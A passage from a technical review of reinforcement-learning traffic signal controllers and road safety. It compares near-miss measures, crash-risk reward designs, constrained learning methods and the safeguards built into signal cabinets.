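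Although the score also includes queues, the results for Tempe's single intersection suggest that DQN beat fixed-time control partly by having fewer near misses. The published scores there are close to the number of near misses divided by 1,800, plus about 0.0026 for each car in the average queue. DQN had 255 near misses and an average queue of 6.9 cars, which gives 0.160, its published score. Fixed-time control scored 0.747. If it had had no more near misses than DQN, its average queue would have been over 230 cars, which is implausible given its average travel time of 198 seconds. If its average queue was about 33 cars, as DQN's was in another test with the same travel time, it would have had roughly 1,200 near misses.

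The same calculation gives max-pressure about 1,000 near misses at this intersection. In some of the benchmark's other tests, its average travel time there was 149 seconds, about the same as DQN's 151. Evidently, two controllers can move traffic about equally fast even when one has several times as many near misses as the other.

For each objective, Al Rafi and colleagues also trained an "oracle", a controller that learned directly in SUMO from the true score. They define regret as the oracle's score minus the tested controller's score, so it measures how much a controller loses by training on the wrong reward. At Tempe's single intersection, PressLight scored −0.173 and the safety oracle scored −0.120, so PressLight's regret was 0.053.

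Comparing the oracles is more useful, because one was trained for efficiency (queues, delay and waiting) and another mainly to avoid near misses. Both were trained in SUMO. The table gives near misses per hour for versions of PressLight, with average travel time in brackets.

| Intersection | Usual reward, trained in CityFlow | Efficiency oracle | Safety oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe 1×1 | 259 (159 s) | 404 (148 s) | 173 (155 s) |
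| Bullhead 1 | 160 (129 s) | 209 (122 s) | 64 (122 s) |
| Cologne 1 | 1,292 (57 s) | about 1,100 (47 s) | 74 (371 s) |

The clearest case is Bullhead 1, where the two oracles had the same travel time but the one trained for efficiency had more than three times as many near misses. This is what the incentive argument predicts for equally fast policies. At Tempe, the safety oracle had less than half as many near misses as the efficiency oracle, but its average trip took 7 seconds longer.

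A low near-miss count can mean that traffic isn't moving. At Cologne, the safety oracle had very few near misses because it left much of the traffic stuck. It served 1,001 vehicles in the hour, compared with 1,995 for the usual PressLight controller. Safety oracles also served 29 to 48 percent fewer vehicles at three other networks. PressLight's regret at Cologne was 0.425, eight times its regret at Tempe, but most of that gap reflects how little it resembled a controller that held up much of the traffic. Al Rafi and colleagues found a similar problem in their fairness objective, where gridlock scored well because it blocked every approach equally. They fixed it by adding a penalty for waiting, which the safety objective lacks.

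Safety training still reduced near misses substantially where traffic kept moving. On the three-signal networks, the oracle cut PressLight's near misses from 531 to 258 in Bullhead City and from 581 to 359 in Cologne, while serving about as many vehicles. Some of this reduction may come from training and testing in the same simulator.

Safety was hard to recover when near misses weren't measured during training. One method, reward inference, estimates the hidden objective from trial runs in SUMO and then retrains the controller in CityFlow, which can't compute near misses. For PressLight, it kept the original policy on seven of the ten networks. Its only large improvements were at single intersections in Cologne and Ingolstadt, where the new policy served far fewer vehicles.

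All the results come from a single random seed, so they don't show how much another training run would differ. The software also counts each vehicle at most once per hour, however many times it comes close to the car ahead. At Cologne 1, the near-miss count under the usual PressLight controller equals 65 percent of the number of vehicles served, which suggests that the threshold picked up many ordinary stops.

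The biggest limitation is that Sim2Signal counts only rear-end near misses. Al Rafi and colleagues justify this by calling them the kind that signal control induces. That is too narrow, because signal control also includes deciding whether to protect left turns, and this decision strongly affected crossing conflicts in FHWA's simulations.

### Fewer stops as an explanation

Efficiency training may reduce rear-end risk because fewer cars have to stop, but leave turning and crossing risk unchanged or increase it, which would reconcile these results with SafeLight.

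Filmed traffic supports the link between stops and rear-end near misses. One of Essa's equations for the expected number of near misses in a signal cycle is

$$E(Y) = V^{1.571}\, e^{-1.768 - 1.266P}$$

where *V* is traffic volume and *P* is the platoon ratio, the share of cars that arrive on green divided by the share of the cycle that is green. If cars arrive evenly, *P* is 1, and a volume of 10 gives 1.8 near misses per cycle. If coordination raises *P* to 1.5, the number falls to 0.95. Other equations in the set show more near misses when queues are longer. A signal that lets more drivers arrive on green should therefore have fewer rear-end near misses, whether or not it learns.

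A controller can reduce delay without reducing stops, though. At Tempe's single intersection, the efficiency oracle had an average queue of 5.1 cars, compared with 11.3 for PressLight, but 56 percent more near misses. The oracle may have switched phases more often and stopped more drivers for less time each. That would fit FHWA's finding that shorter cycles add conflicts, but neither Al Rafi and colleagues nor Karbasi and colleagues report the number of stops or phase changes.

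The pattern at Tempe did not hold on every network. Across nine of the networks, the DQN efficiency oracle had fewer near misses than the usual DQN controller on four, more on three and about the same number on two. The largest fall, 24 percent, was on the 16-signal network. So efficiency training seems to reliably reduce rear-end near misses compared with a poor fixed plan, but further gains in efficiency can increase or decrease them.

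There is much less evidence about turning and crossing. In the study by Karbasi and colleagues, crossing near misses fell slightly, but the learned controller had no permitted turns to mishandle. SafeLight's controller did, and its drivers often ignored vehicles already in the junction. The studies also differ in other ways:

| | SafeLight | Karbasi and colleagues | Sim2Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
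| Event counted | Collisions | Rear-end and crossing near misses | Rear-end near misses, scored together with queues |
| Simulated drivers | Reckless inside the junction | Careful | Careful |
| Left turns under the learned controller | Permitted | Protected | Crossing paths not scored |
| Signals per network | 1 | 1 | 1 to 16 |
| Result against fixed-time control | 3.5 times as many collisions in one test | 71% fewer near misses | Better score on all 10 networks |

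Whether learned control appears safer than fixed-time control can depend on which events a study counts, as two studies of Cologne intersections show. Du and colleagues found more collisions under learned control than under fixed-time control at one intersection. Al Rafi and colleagues, also using a single intersection, gave both learned controllers a better safety score than fixed-time control. Both findings could be true of the same signal, because a controller can reduce braking behind queues and still let careless drivers enter gaps that are too small.

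No single experiment has yet tested the whole explanation. Such a test would need a junction with permitted left turns and a well-timed actuated signal for comparison. Researchers would run the same trained controller with careful and careless drivers and track stops, phase changes, both types of near miss and collisions, all of which SUMO can already record. If the explanation is right, rear-end near misses should rise with the number of stops, and left-turn collisions should rise with the number of permitted turns made against heavy oncoming traffic.

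## Experiments that add crash risk to the reward

Training a signal only for efficiency has an unpredictable effect on near misses. *Adaptive Traffic Signal's Safety and Efficiency Improvement* (2024) notes the same inconsistency for adaptive signals in general, with some studies finding more conflicts under systems built to improve traffic flow and others finding fewer. An obvious remedy is to include crash risk in the reward. Because crashes are too rare to learn from, researchers use an estimate of risk that changes with every signal cycle or every few seconds. (Reward shaping, which Du and colleagues tested, instead penalizes phases that break a rule about left turns.)

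In simulation, adding crash risk to the reward changes how signals behave and usually lowers the estimated risk. It is less clear whether crashes would fall too, because researchers often evaluate a controller with the same risk estimate they used to train it. Most of the experiments cover only one intersection.

### Three reward designs

The simplest design is a weighted sum. If *D* is the delay that follows a decision, in vehicle-seconds, and *N* is the expected number of near misses, the reward is

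$$r = -(D + wN)$$

The weight *w* is the amount of delay the designer would accept to avoid one near miss. Suppose a signal has to choose between a phase with permitted left turns and one with protected left turns. Over the next cycle, the permitted phase would cause 100 vehicle-seconds of delay and 0.5 near misses, while the protected phase would cause 130 vehicle-seconds and 0.1 near misses.

| Weight *w* | Reward for permitted turns | Reward for protected turns | Phase chosen |
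|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | −130 | Permitted |
| 50 | −125 | −135 | Permitted |
| 100 | −150 | −140 | Protected |

The choice flips at a weight of 75.

A second design learns one set of Q-values for safety and another for efficiency, and combines them only when the signal picks a phase:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[ w_s\,Q_s(s,a) + w_e\,Q_e(s,a) \right]$$

*Adaptive Transit Signal Priority Control for Traffic Safety and Efficiency Optimization* (2024), a study of bus priority at an intersection in Changsha, China, combines Q-values in this way. Its safety reward counts near misses by time to collision (TTC), and its efficiency reward measures waiting time. An engineer can then see how each phase is expected to affect near misses and waiting time. However, a Q-value also depends on later decisions. If the efficiency values assume that every later phase will minimize waiting, and the safety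 values assume that every later phase will minimize near misses, their sum doesn't predict the results of the controller that actually runs. The sum is exact only when both sets of values assume that the same combined rule chooses the later phases.

A third design puts a price on the risk in each signal cycle. Chan, Nassir and colleagues (2025), in *Preemptive crash risk reduction through a real-time cost-based safety prediction model*, add up a cost for every near miss *x*:

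$$\text{safety cost} = \sum_x e^{-\text{TTC}(x)/0.5} \times P_{\text{injury}}(x) \times V(x)$$

The first factor stands for the chance that the near miss ends in a crash. The second is the chance that the crash would kill or severely injure at least one of the two drivers. It depends on the angle between the vehicles and the sudden change in speed. *V* is an official price for the crash's level of severity, from A\$10,338 for property damage to A\$7.8 million for a death. Delay costs A\$36.30 per vehicle-hour, so these prices determine how heavily crash risk is weighted against delay.

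Chan and colleagues ran 60 simulations to estimate the cost of a single traffic situation, which is far too slow for training, so they trained a second model to predict the cost from current traffic and the upcoming signal phases. Its predictions explained 52 to 69 percent of the variation in cost, depending on the order of phases.

### What a near miss is worth

The weight in the first design implies a certain number of near misses per crash. At \$20 per hour of delay, the break-even weight of 75 vehicle-seconds is worth 42 cents. If an average crash costs \$56,000, as in the earlier estimate from Louisiana's mix of severities, 42 cents per near miss is correct only if about one near miss in 134,000 ends in a crash.

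The actual ratio depends on how researchers count near misses. The table below compares three counts. The ratios for the first two are very rough because they divide simulated near misses by the Louisiana crash rate.

| Basis for the count | Near misses per crash | Fair weight (vehicle-seconds) | Phase chosen in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHWA's simulated junction, 132 per hour | 28,000 | 360 | Protected |
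| Karbasi and colleagues' fixed plan, 2.4 per vehicle | 740,000 | 14 | Permitted |
| Chan and colleagues' formula at a TTC of 1.5 seconds | 20 | 500,000 | Protected |

With the same reward weights on the same street, the signal would switch to a different phase depending on which software counted the near misses. A designer therefore can't take a weight from one study and use it in another.

The formula in the last row produces extreme costs for severe near misses. It gives a near miss with a TTC of 1 second a 13.5 percent chance of becoming a crash. If that crash had a 75 percent chance of killing or severely injuring someone, the near miss would cost about A\$51,500, as much as 1,400 vehicle-hours of delay. A mild rear-end near miss with the same TTC and a 5 percent chance of severe injury would cost A\$70. A controller trained on these costs would learn mostly from a few severe near misses.

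Other researchers try several weights and keep the one that works best. In Changsha, a 5:5 ratio of safety to efficiency gave the best balance. When all the cars were connected and automated, buses waited an average of 4.93 seconds and had 0.4 near misses each. Equal weights don't necessarily make safety and efficiency equally important, because the two Q-values may use different units. If one counted near misses and the other counted seconds, a near miss would be as bad as one second of waiting.

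Afriyie, Amankwah-Nkyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning Model for Adaptive Traffic Signal Optimization*, searched more systematically. They simulated a signal near a work zone where two lanes merge into one, and trained it on

$$r = -w_L L - w_C C - w_S S + w_V V$$

where *L* is the length of the queue behind the lane closure, *C* the risk of a conflict between merging vehicles, *S* a measure of stop-and-go traffic and *V* the average speed. They trained 20 controllers with randomly drawn weights and discarded any that another controller matched or beat on every objective. Five were left. All the values below are on a common scale, and lower is better except for speed.

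| Controller | Weight on merge risk | Resulting merge risk | Queue behind closure | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| 19 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| 11 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 18 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| 17 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.79 |

The controller with the highest weight on merge risk had the lowest risk, but controller 17, which had the lowest weight, had the second-lowest risk. Each set of weights produced only one trained controller, so random variation in training may have mattered as much as the weights.

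Controller 4 beats the other four on every measure in the table and on stop-and-go traffic. Afriyie and colleagues say that no controller was best on every measure, so any real trade-off must involve objectives they didn't tabulate, such as waiting time. In this work zone, shorter queues and safer merging seem to have occurred together. That is plausible for merging, but it provides little evidence about left turns, because each approach had its own green, so no driver had to turn across oncoming traffic.

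### Learning from crash records and filmed near misses

Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Objective reinforcement learning approach for improving safety at intersections*, measured safety with a real-time crash prediction model, which estimates from current traffic how likely a crash is in the near future. They trained a controller to improve both efficiency and safety at one simulated intersection, based on real traffic data from Florida. The controller did better on both than the timing the local agency used. They also extracted simpler rules from the controller that an agency could apply to ordinary signals.

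Unlike near-miss counts, a crash prediction model has the advantage of being linked to real crashes. But the link is a correlation found under the old signal timing. If crashes tend to follow long queues because both happen at rush hour, a controller could lower the predicted risk by shortening queues without preventing the crashes.

Essa instead based the safety reward on the equations fitted to filmed rear-end near misses. These equations give the controller feedback after every cycle, so it doesn't have to learn from crashes, which are rare. Essa trained the controller in simulation and tested it with traffic data from two intersections in British Columbia. It improved both safety and traffic flow compared with actuated control, a stronger baseline than the fixed plans used in many other studies. However, the reward covers only rear-end risk, so the controller can't learn from it when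 permitted left turns are dangerous.

### Estimating crashes from the closest calls

Counting near misses gives a mild one the same weight as a very close call. Researchers at the University of British Columbia therefore used extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of yearly maximums. In traffic, researchers can record the closest call in each signal cycle and use those records to estimate how often it would be a collision.

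Let *z* be minus the TTC of the closest call in a cycle. A TTC of 2 seconds gives *z* = −2, and a collision is *z* = 0. Maximums like these tend to follow a generalized extreme value distribution, which gives

$$P(\text{crash in a cycle}) = 1 - \exp\left(-\left[1 - \frac{\xi\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right)$$

Here μ is roughly the typical value of *z*, σ is its spread, and ξ describes how quickly extreme values become rare. Suppose, for illustration, that σ = 0.5 and ξ = −0.2. If μ is −2, the chance of a crash is about 1 in 3,100 cycles. If the closest calls are typically half a second closer, so that μ is −1.5, the chance rises to about 1 in 100. The method is attractive because researchers can observe ordinary near misses in hours, and a modest shift in them implies a large change in crashes.

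They also show how sensitive the estimate is to ξ. With μ at −2, changing ξ from −0.2 to −0.1 makes a crash 19 times as likely. Yet ξ depends on the most extreme near misses, for which data are scarcest.

With μ at −2.6 and ξ at −0.2, the distribution ends before it reaches a collision, so the estimated risk is exactly zero. A reward based on crash risk then does not increase when the controller makes a safe cycle safer. The researchers therefore also tested the cycle's return level as a reward. A return level is a value that only rare events exceed, and it still differs between cycles with zero estimated risk. If it is below zero, the model predicts no crash risk.

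The US Department of Transportation's *Machine Learning Study on Two Signalized Intersections* (2023) compares a Q-learning controller trained with each reward to the existing actuated control at two intersections in Surrey, British Columbia. The table shows how many cycles had any estimated crash risk.

| Intersection | Actuated control | Trained on crash risk | Trained on return level |
|---|---|---|---|
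| First | 103 | 18 | 13 |
| Second | 139 | 22 | 29 |

Average travel time fell by 16 percent with the crash-risk reward and by 7 percent with the return-level reward. The number of stops fell by 32 and 10 percent, respectively. Across both intersections, each reward removed about 83 percent of the risky cycles, so fewer stops can't explain the whole reduction. The longest queues shrank by almost the same amount under both rewards, and queues are one of the traffic measures in the risk model, so shorter queues probably explain a large part of it.

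These results depend on how many vehicles report their position and speed. Estimated risk fell by 43 to 45 percent when half of all vehicles did. The US Department of Transportation warns that there may be no significant safety benefit when fewer than 20 percent do. However, Reyad (2025), in *Advancing intersection safety with adaptive traffic signal control*, describes a controller of this kind as effective even with a low share of connected vehicles.

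### From one signal to several

Reyad's thesis also includes the work most relevant to networks of learning signals, two multi-agent controllers for a corridor of three intersections. One is decentralized and the other centralized, and both use a safety reward based on extreme near misses. Reyad concludes that the controllers can substantially improve safety while maintaining or improving traffic flow.

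A purely local reward can penalize one signal for a platoon of vehicles that its neighbor sent at the wrong time. With a reward covering the whole corridor, a central controller could adjust the upstream signal instead. Central control is harder to scale up, though, because the number of possible phase combinations grows quickly with each added signal.

Khamis and Gomaa (2014), in *Adaptive multi-objective reinforcement learning with hybrid exploration for traffic signal control*, trained multiple signals on seven objectives. These included avoiding accidents, especially in residential areas, as well as shortening waits, increasing flow and keeping speeds moderate to save fuel. Compared with a controller trained only to reduce waiting, theirs cut average trip time to about an eighth and waiting time to about a sixth.

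Those results are for traffic flow, so they don't show that the accident objective prevented accidents. The sixfold improvement in waiting also calls for caution, because the baseline was trained only to reduce waiting and should have been hard to beat. It probably learned poorly. Gong later trained a decentralized multi-agent controller for a simulated real-world network, but evaluated it on travel time and added the safety objective at only one intersection.

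### When the price of risk changes the timing

Chan and colleagues first tested their pricing model without reinforcement learning. At a simulated intersection in Melbourne, they searched for the signal phases with the lowest predicted safety cost. (Australians drive on the left, so the dangerous turn is the right turn.) With 20 southbound right-turning vehicles per quarter-hour, the search selected a 15-second phase with permitted turns. When that number reached 175 and northbound left turns also increased, it selected 45 seconds of protected right turns followed by 5 seconds of permitted ones. An engineer might make similar choices.

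They then used the model in the reward of a learned controller, but gave the controller a much narrower choice. Every option was 10 to 30 seconds of permitted turns followed by 5 seconds of protected turns. The controller could change the length of the green but not the time for protected turns, the setting most clearly linked to crashes. The results are hourly costs in Australian dollars, averaged over the last 50 training episodes.

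| Reward | Safety cost | Delay cost | Total | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay only | 1,376 | 966 | 2,342 | 44.9 s |
| Delay and crash risk | 1,356 | 1,024 | 2,380 | 46.8 s |
| Delay and severity, treating every near miss as a crash | 210,376 | 3,641 | 214,017 | 82.2 s |

Adding crash risk to the reward reduced the safety cost by 1.4 percent but raised the total cost by 1.6 percent. Chan and colleagues attribute the weak result to the limited options and to the difficulty of optimizing two objectives at once. The limited options don't fully explain the result, because both controllers had the same ones. The delay-only controller found a policy with a lower total cost, so the controller trained on the total could in principle have found it too. The difference is small, and the controller trained on the total may have needed more or better training, likely because its reward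 was noisier.

Travel time nearly doubled under the third controller because its safety term outweighed the rest of the reward. Travel time also rose when Al Rafi and colleagues trained a controller mainly to avoid near misses in Cologne.

The prices also look too high to take literally. A safety cost of A\$1,376 per hour, for ten such hours a day, adds up to about A\$5 million a year at a single intersection, which is equivalent to one death about every 19 months.

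### Pedestrians who cross on red

All the rewards described so far concern collisions between vehicles. In *Regulating jaywalking behaviour in adaptive traffic signal control*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to reduce both delay and the number of pedestrians who cross on red.

Chan and colleagues simulated three types of pedestrian. About 14 percent cross immediately, 36 percent wait for a while and then look for a gap in traffic, and 50 percent always wait for green. In the model's formula, the chance that a pedestrian in the second group is unwilling to wait any longer is about 22 times higher after 100 seconds than after 50. A pedestrian has a 6 percent chance of accepting a 2-second gap and a 75 percent chance of accepting one of 5 seconds or more. A signal can therefore reduce crossing on red by shortening the wait, and Chan and colleagues also let it stop all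 vehicles while pedestrians cross.

The reward is minus the sum of delay and jaywalking, each rescaled so that the lowest value seen so far is 0 and the highest is 1. Rescaling avoids choosing a weight by hand, but the weight then depends on which extreme values happen to have occurred. If delay has ranged from 0 to 2,000 seconds per cycle and jaywalking from 0 to 10 people, one jaywalker counts as much as 200 seconds of delay. A later cycle with 20 jaywalkers would reduce that to 100 seconds.

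Chan and colleagues simulated 500 hours at one Melbourne intersection for each of four levels of demand. They compared actuated control with one controller trained on delay alone and another trained on delay and jaywalking. Safety costs are in Australian dollars per hour.

| Demand | Jaywalkers per hour: actuated / delay / delay and jaywalking | Vehicle safety cost: actuated / delay / delay and jaywalking |
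|---|---|---|
| Peak | 194 / 85 / 78 | 9,993 / 12,987 / 29,807 |
| Moderate | 120 / 64 / 60 | 4,018 / 20,990 / 4,929 |
| Heavy traffic toward one destination | 149 / 66 / 64 | 4,575 / 1,538 / 2,203 |
| Heavy traffic leaving one place | 137 / 68 / 68 | 3,481 / 1,694 / 3,793 |

The controller trained to reduce both delay and jaywalking had 50 to 60 percent fewer jaywalkers than actuated control. The one trained on delay alone did almost as well, because its reward counted delay for both pedestrians and drivers. Most of the improvement therefore came from counting pedestrians' delay, which most learned signals don't do.

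The vehicle safety cost appears to triple at peak demand, but this may be due to a single event. If one near miss in 500 hours were priced as a death, it would add about A\$15,600 to the hourly average and produce a standard deviation of about A\$349,000, close to the reported A\$347,728. The high cost under the delay reward at moderate demand has the same pattern. Such an event needs a TTC of practically zero, so it may have been a collision or even a fault in the simulation. The averages can't show whether the controller made traffic more dangerous at peak times.

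Pedestrian safety costs were also noisy. At peak demand they fell by 13 percent, from A\$482 to A\$421, a change that could easily be due to chance. The 60 percent drop in jaywalking doesn't establish a similar drop in risk to pedestrians, because many people who cross on red do so when no car is near.

The results also depended on the learning algorithm. With the same reward but a different algorithm, the signal at peak demand had 73 percent fewer jaywalkers and 55 percent less vehicle delay than actuated control, but a 91 percent higher pedestrian safety cost. That increase is about twice its standard error, so the evidence for it is suggestive but not certain.

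### Other meanings of "risk-sensitive"

In reinforcement learning, "risk" often means the chance of a bad score, whatever the score measures, so a "risk-sensitive" traffic signal may not take crashes into account.

One common risk-sensitive objective is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst cases. For the worst 5 percent,

$$\text{CVaR}_{5\%}(L) = E\left[L \mid L \text{ is among the worst 5 percent of outcomes}\right]$$

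Suppose one controller causes 10 hours of delay every day. Another causes 5 hours on 95 days out of 100 and 85 hours on the other five. The second has the lower average, 9 hours, but its CVaR is 85 hours compared with 10 for the first. Ordinary training would favor the second controller, while training on CVaR would favor the first.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst hours, is of limited use for crashes. At the Louisiana crash rate, only about one simulated hour in 210 has a crash, so the worst 5 percent of hours would include every crash. The CVaR of hourly crash costs would then be exactly 20 times the average and would rank controllers in the same order. For a cost that combines delay and crashes, using CVaR would be much like giving crashes 20 times the weight. CVaR would single out the most severe crashes only if the designer averaged over less than the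 worst 0.5 percent of hours, which would require an enormous amount of simulation.

Distributionally robust training guards against a different danger, that traffic on the street will differ from traffic in training. After the signals in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* had trained on evenly balanced traffic, the researchers built eight other patterns of demand, one from recorded traffic in Athens and seven synthetic. If $J_k(\theta)$ is the expected return of policy θ under pattern *k*, the aim is to raise the worst of them:

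$$\max_\theta \; \min_k \; J_k(\theta)$$

To do this, they trained a second program as an opponent. Every ten minutes of simulated time, it mixes the eight patterns in the proportions it predicts will cause the most waiting. They then trained the signals further on these mixtures. This shortened queues, and it raised speeds by up to 38 percent in the worst-performing cases. The signals also improved on a road network they had not been trained on.

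The opponent in this method searches for traffic that causes congestion, and the signals' reward depends only on speed and queues. Better performance in unusual traffic might prevent some crashes, since conflicts rise steeply as roads fill up, but the experiment didn't test that. Researchers could adapt the method by having the opponent search for traffic that causes the most near misses.

Muyang Fan's multi-agent study does aim a risk-sensitive method at collisions, but it trained robot vehicles, not signals.

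### Grading a controller on its own risk estimate

A controller trained to reduce an estimate of crash risk will tend to learn behavior that the estimate wrongly rates as safe. If researchers evaluate the controller with the same estimate, those errors look like safety improvements. This could affect the extreme value results from Surrey and the work-zone study, where merge risk fell from 0.29 under adaptive control to 0.18 under a reward that penalized the same measure of merge risk. Afriyie and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't model crashes directly. Chan and colleagues built and tested their pricing model in the same simulation of one intersection.

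A controller rewarded for reducing estimated near misses could learn to shorten the signal cycle, even if that increases conflicts. Essa's equation for near misses per cycle gives 5.3 expected near misses for a cycle that serves 20 evenly arriving vehicles, but a total of 3.6 for two shorter cycles that serve 10 each. Halving the cycle would therefore cut the estimated risk by about a third. The controller trained on Chan and colleagues' prices also moved toward shorter greens. In FHWA's simulations, however, shorter cycles added conflicts.

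These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because they come from different places and are counts of different things. But Essa fitted the equation to cycles that were busy or quiet because of demand, so it may not describe what happens when a controller splits the same demand into more cycles, each with its own yellow light.

Leaving safety out of the reward gives it a weight of zero, which is a good argument for including a risk term, even one based on a flawed estimate. But that argument doesn't show that any particular term helps. Even by its own measure, the Melbourne pricing experiment added A\$58 an hour in delay costs for A\$19 in estimated safety benefits.

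A better approach is to train a signal on one measure and test it on another. Chan and colleagues did this in the jaywalking study. They left safety costs out of the reward, and jaywalking fell sharply without a clear fall in pedestrian safety costs. Researchers could also train a signal on Essa's equations and test it with careless drivers, or train one on extreme near misses and score it with a separate crash prediction model. If estimated risk fell on every measure, errors in any one of them would be much less likely to explain the result.

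Separate measures for each type of crash would also show whether the controller had reduced one type while increasing another. A reward for fewer rear-end crashes could favor permitted left turns if they shortened queues, and a reward for fewer jaywalkers could make drivers stop more often. Assigning a dollar cost to every crash accounts for these trade-offs only if the model includes all the important crash types. Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Step Adaptive Traffic Control (MOMSATC)*, criticize single rewards for hiding such trade-offs. Their controller predicts pedestrian risk, vehicle risk and delay separately, then chooses signal timings according to explicit priorities. It uses predictive control instead of reinforcement learning, and in a case study it reduced both kinds of risk with a moderate increase in delay.

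A learned controller could also keep the objectives separate by learning one Q-value for each type of crash. The designer would still have to decide how many extra rear-end crashes to accept to prevent one pedestrian death, or set a limit on each type of crash and use Lagrange multipliers to adjust the weights during training.

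## Experiments that restrict what the controller may do

A designer who can't decide how heavily to weigh crash risk can instead limit what the signal can do. At every ordinary signal, the equipment in the roadside cabinet already enforces some limits, whichever program chooses the phases. Researchers have added others, either by penalizing a controller during training until it stays within a limit or by removing forbidden phases from its options.

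### What the cabinet enforces

US signal controllers commonly organize phases in a ring-and-barrier structure. *Enabling Real-Time Phase Control in Traffic Signal Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Zhang, Zachár and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version for a four-way intersection, which has eight phases, four in each of two rings. Phases in the same ring conflict, so each ring shows only one at a time. A barrier separates the main street's phases from the side street's, and both rings have to cross it together. For example, a northbound left turn can't run alongside eastbound through traffic. The structure allows eight of the 28 possible pairs of phases.

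The controller also times the minimum green, the yellow, any red clearance and the pedestrian intervals. An outside program can request a new phase, but the controller finishes these intervals first. According to FHWA, if a pedestrian who has pushed the button needs longer than the maximum green, the controller holds the vehicle green until the flashing "don't walk" ends.

A signal monitor, separate from the controller, sets the junction flashing if conflicting greens appear. Balke, Sunkari and colleagues (2023) explain in *Traffic Signal Program Handbook* that it also checks for missing voltage on a lamp circuit and faults in the controller's own power. TxDOT's *Traffic Signals Manual* recommends all-red flashing for every malfunction. Caltrans (2026) allows a monitor to set the signals flashing at any moment, whereas a scheduled change to flashing must wait for a suitable point in the cycle.

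The monitor needs a list of which movements conflict at its intersection. Technicians in Toronto test each monitor against its intersection's conflict sheet, under the City of Toronto's *Maintenance Recommendation for Conflict Monitor Check Procedure* (2012). Some monitors also check that the yellow and red last long enough, but the procedure includes that test only "where installed". At intersections without this check, the controller may be the only device enforcing the clearance time.

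| Protection | Crashes it helps prevent | Crashes it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-and-barrier rules and monitor | Angle and left-turn crashes caused by conflicting greens | Crashes during permitted left turns or red-light running |
| Minimum green | Rear-end crashes when a new green ends unexpectedly soon | Rear-end crashes when a longer green ends with cars in the decision zone |
| Yellow and red clearance | Angle crashes with drivers who enter late | Angle crashes with drivers who enter well after the red |
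| Walk and pedestrian clearance | Crashes with cross traffic that gets a green too early | Crashes with turning vehicles or with people crossing on red |

These protections give designers a strong reason to think that a learned controller will be safe enough. Even a program that picked phases at random would produce a legal sequence of lights. Ordinary signals already cope with bad input. According to FHWA, a failed detector normally registers a waiting vehicle all the time, so its phase runs to the maximum green in every cycle. The intersection becomes less efficient, but the clearance times and the ban on conflicting greens still apply. A badly trained controller could do little beyond what a broken detector or a poor timing plan can already do.

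Poor timing plans do affect crashes, however, and the cabinet accepts a wide range of settings, which weakens this argument. With a 10-second minimum green and 5 seconds of clearance, a signal can end at most 240 greens an hour. The 3-second minimum that Zhang and colleagues used in their laboratory would allow 450. An agency interested only in delay would have a reason to choose the lower setting. FHWA cites simulations of actuated signals in which delay was lowest with minimum greens under 4 seconds and rose slightly as the minimum increased from 4 to 8. The cabinet also can't protect a driver who misjudges a gap during a permitted left turn, and most collisions under Du and colleagues' efficiency-trained controller seem to have happened during such turns.

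### Setting a limit instead of a price

Constrained reinforcement learning lets a designer add limits of their own. The controller earns a reward for efficiency as usual, but each step also has a cost $c_t$, such as the number of near misses. Training looks for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected cost stays within a limit *d*:

$$\max_\pi \; E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

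The usual method turns this into an ordinary training problem with a changing penalty. If *R* is the expected return and *C* the expected cost, the controller maximizes

$$R - \lambda\,(C - d)$$

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the price of exceeding the limit. After each round of training, the program adjusts it with a step size η:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C - d)\right)$$

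The price rises while the controller breaks the limit and falls when the controller has room to spare.

Suppose the limit is 0.10 near misses per cycle, λ starts at 1 and η is 2. Policy A has a return of 10.0 and causes 0.30 near misses per cycle. Policy B has a return of 9.7 and causes 0.05.

| | λ | Score of A | Score of B | Better policy | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First update | 1.0 | 9.80 | 9.75 | A | 1.0 + 2(0.30 − 0.10) = 1.4 |
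| Second update | 1.4 | 9.72 | 9.77 | B | 1.4 + 2(0.05 − 0.10) = 1.3 |

Two more updates would bring λ down to 1.1, and A would win again. Training can swing back and forth like this, so a controller that met its limit on average across training may not meet it when training stops. Researchers have to test the final policy separately.

When the controller has a limit on near misses instead of a penalty for each one, the designer no longer has to guess how many seconds of delay equal one near miss. But the limit, like the penalty, still depends on how the software counts near misses.

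### MAPPO-LCE

In their 2022 review, Chen and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet applied constrained methods to traffic signals. Satheesh and Powell (2025) applied one to networks of up to 48 signals in *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control*. Their method, MAPPO-LCE (multi-agent proximal policy optimization with a Lagrange cost estimator), uses one policy network for all the signals. A separate network, the cost estimator, learns to predict how badly each action will break the limits, and the program uses these predictions to adjust the Lagrange multiplier λ.

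Satheesh and Powell defined three constraints:

| Constraint | What it limits | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GreenTime | How long a light stays green | 40 time steps |
| PhaseSkip | How many phase changes in a row pass over the same phase | 16 |
| GreenSkip | How many phase changes in a row leave the same light red | 4 |

The paper uses "time step" for both one second and a ten-second decision, so the GreenTime threshold could be either 40 seconds or nearly seven minutes. The paper scores each constraint by the share of lights or phases that break it, averaged over all intersections. GreenTime and GreenSkip do not apply to right turns, which always have a green light.

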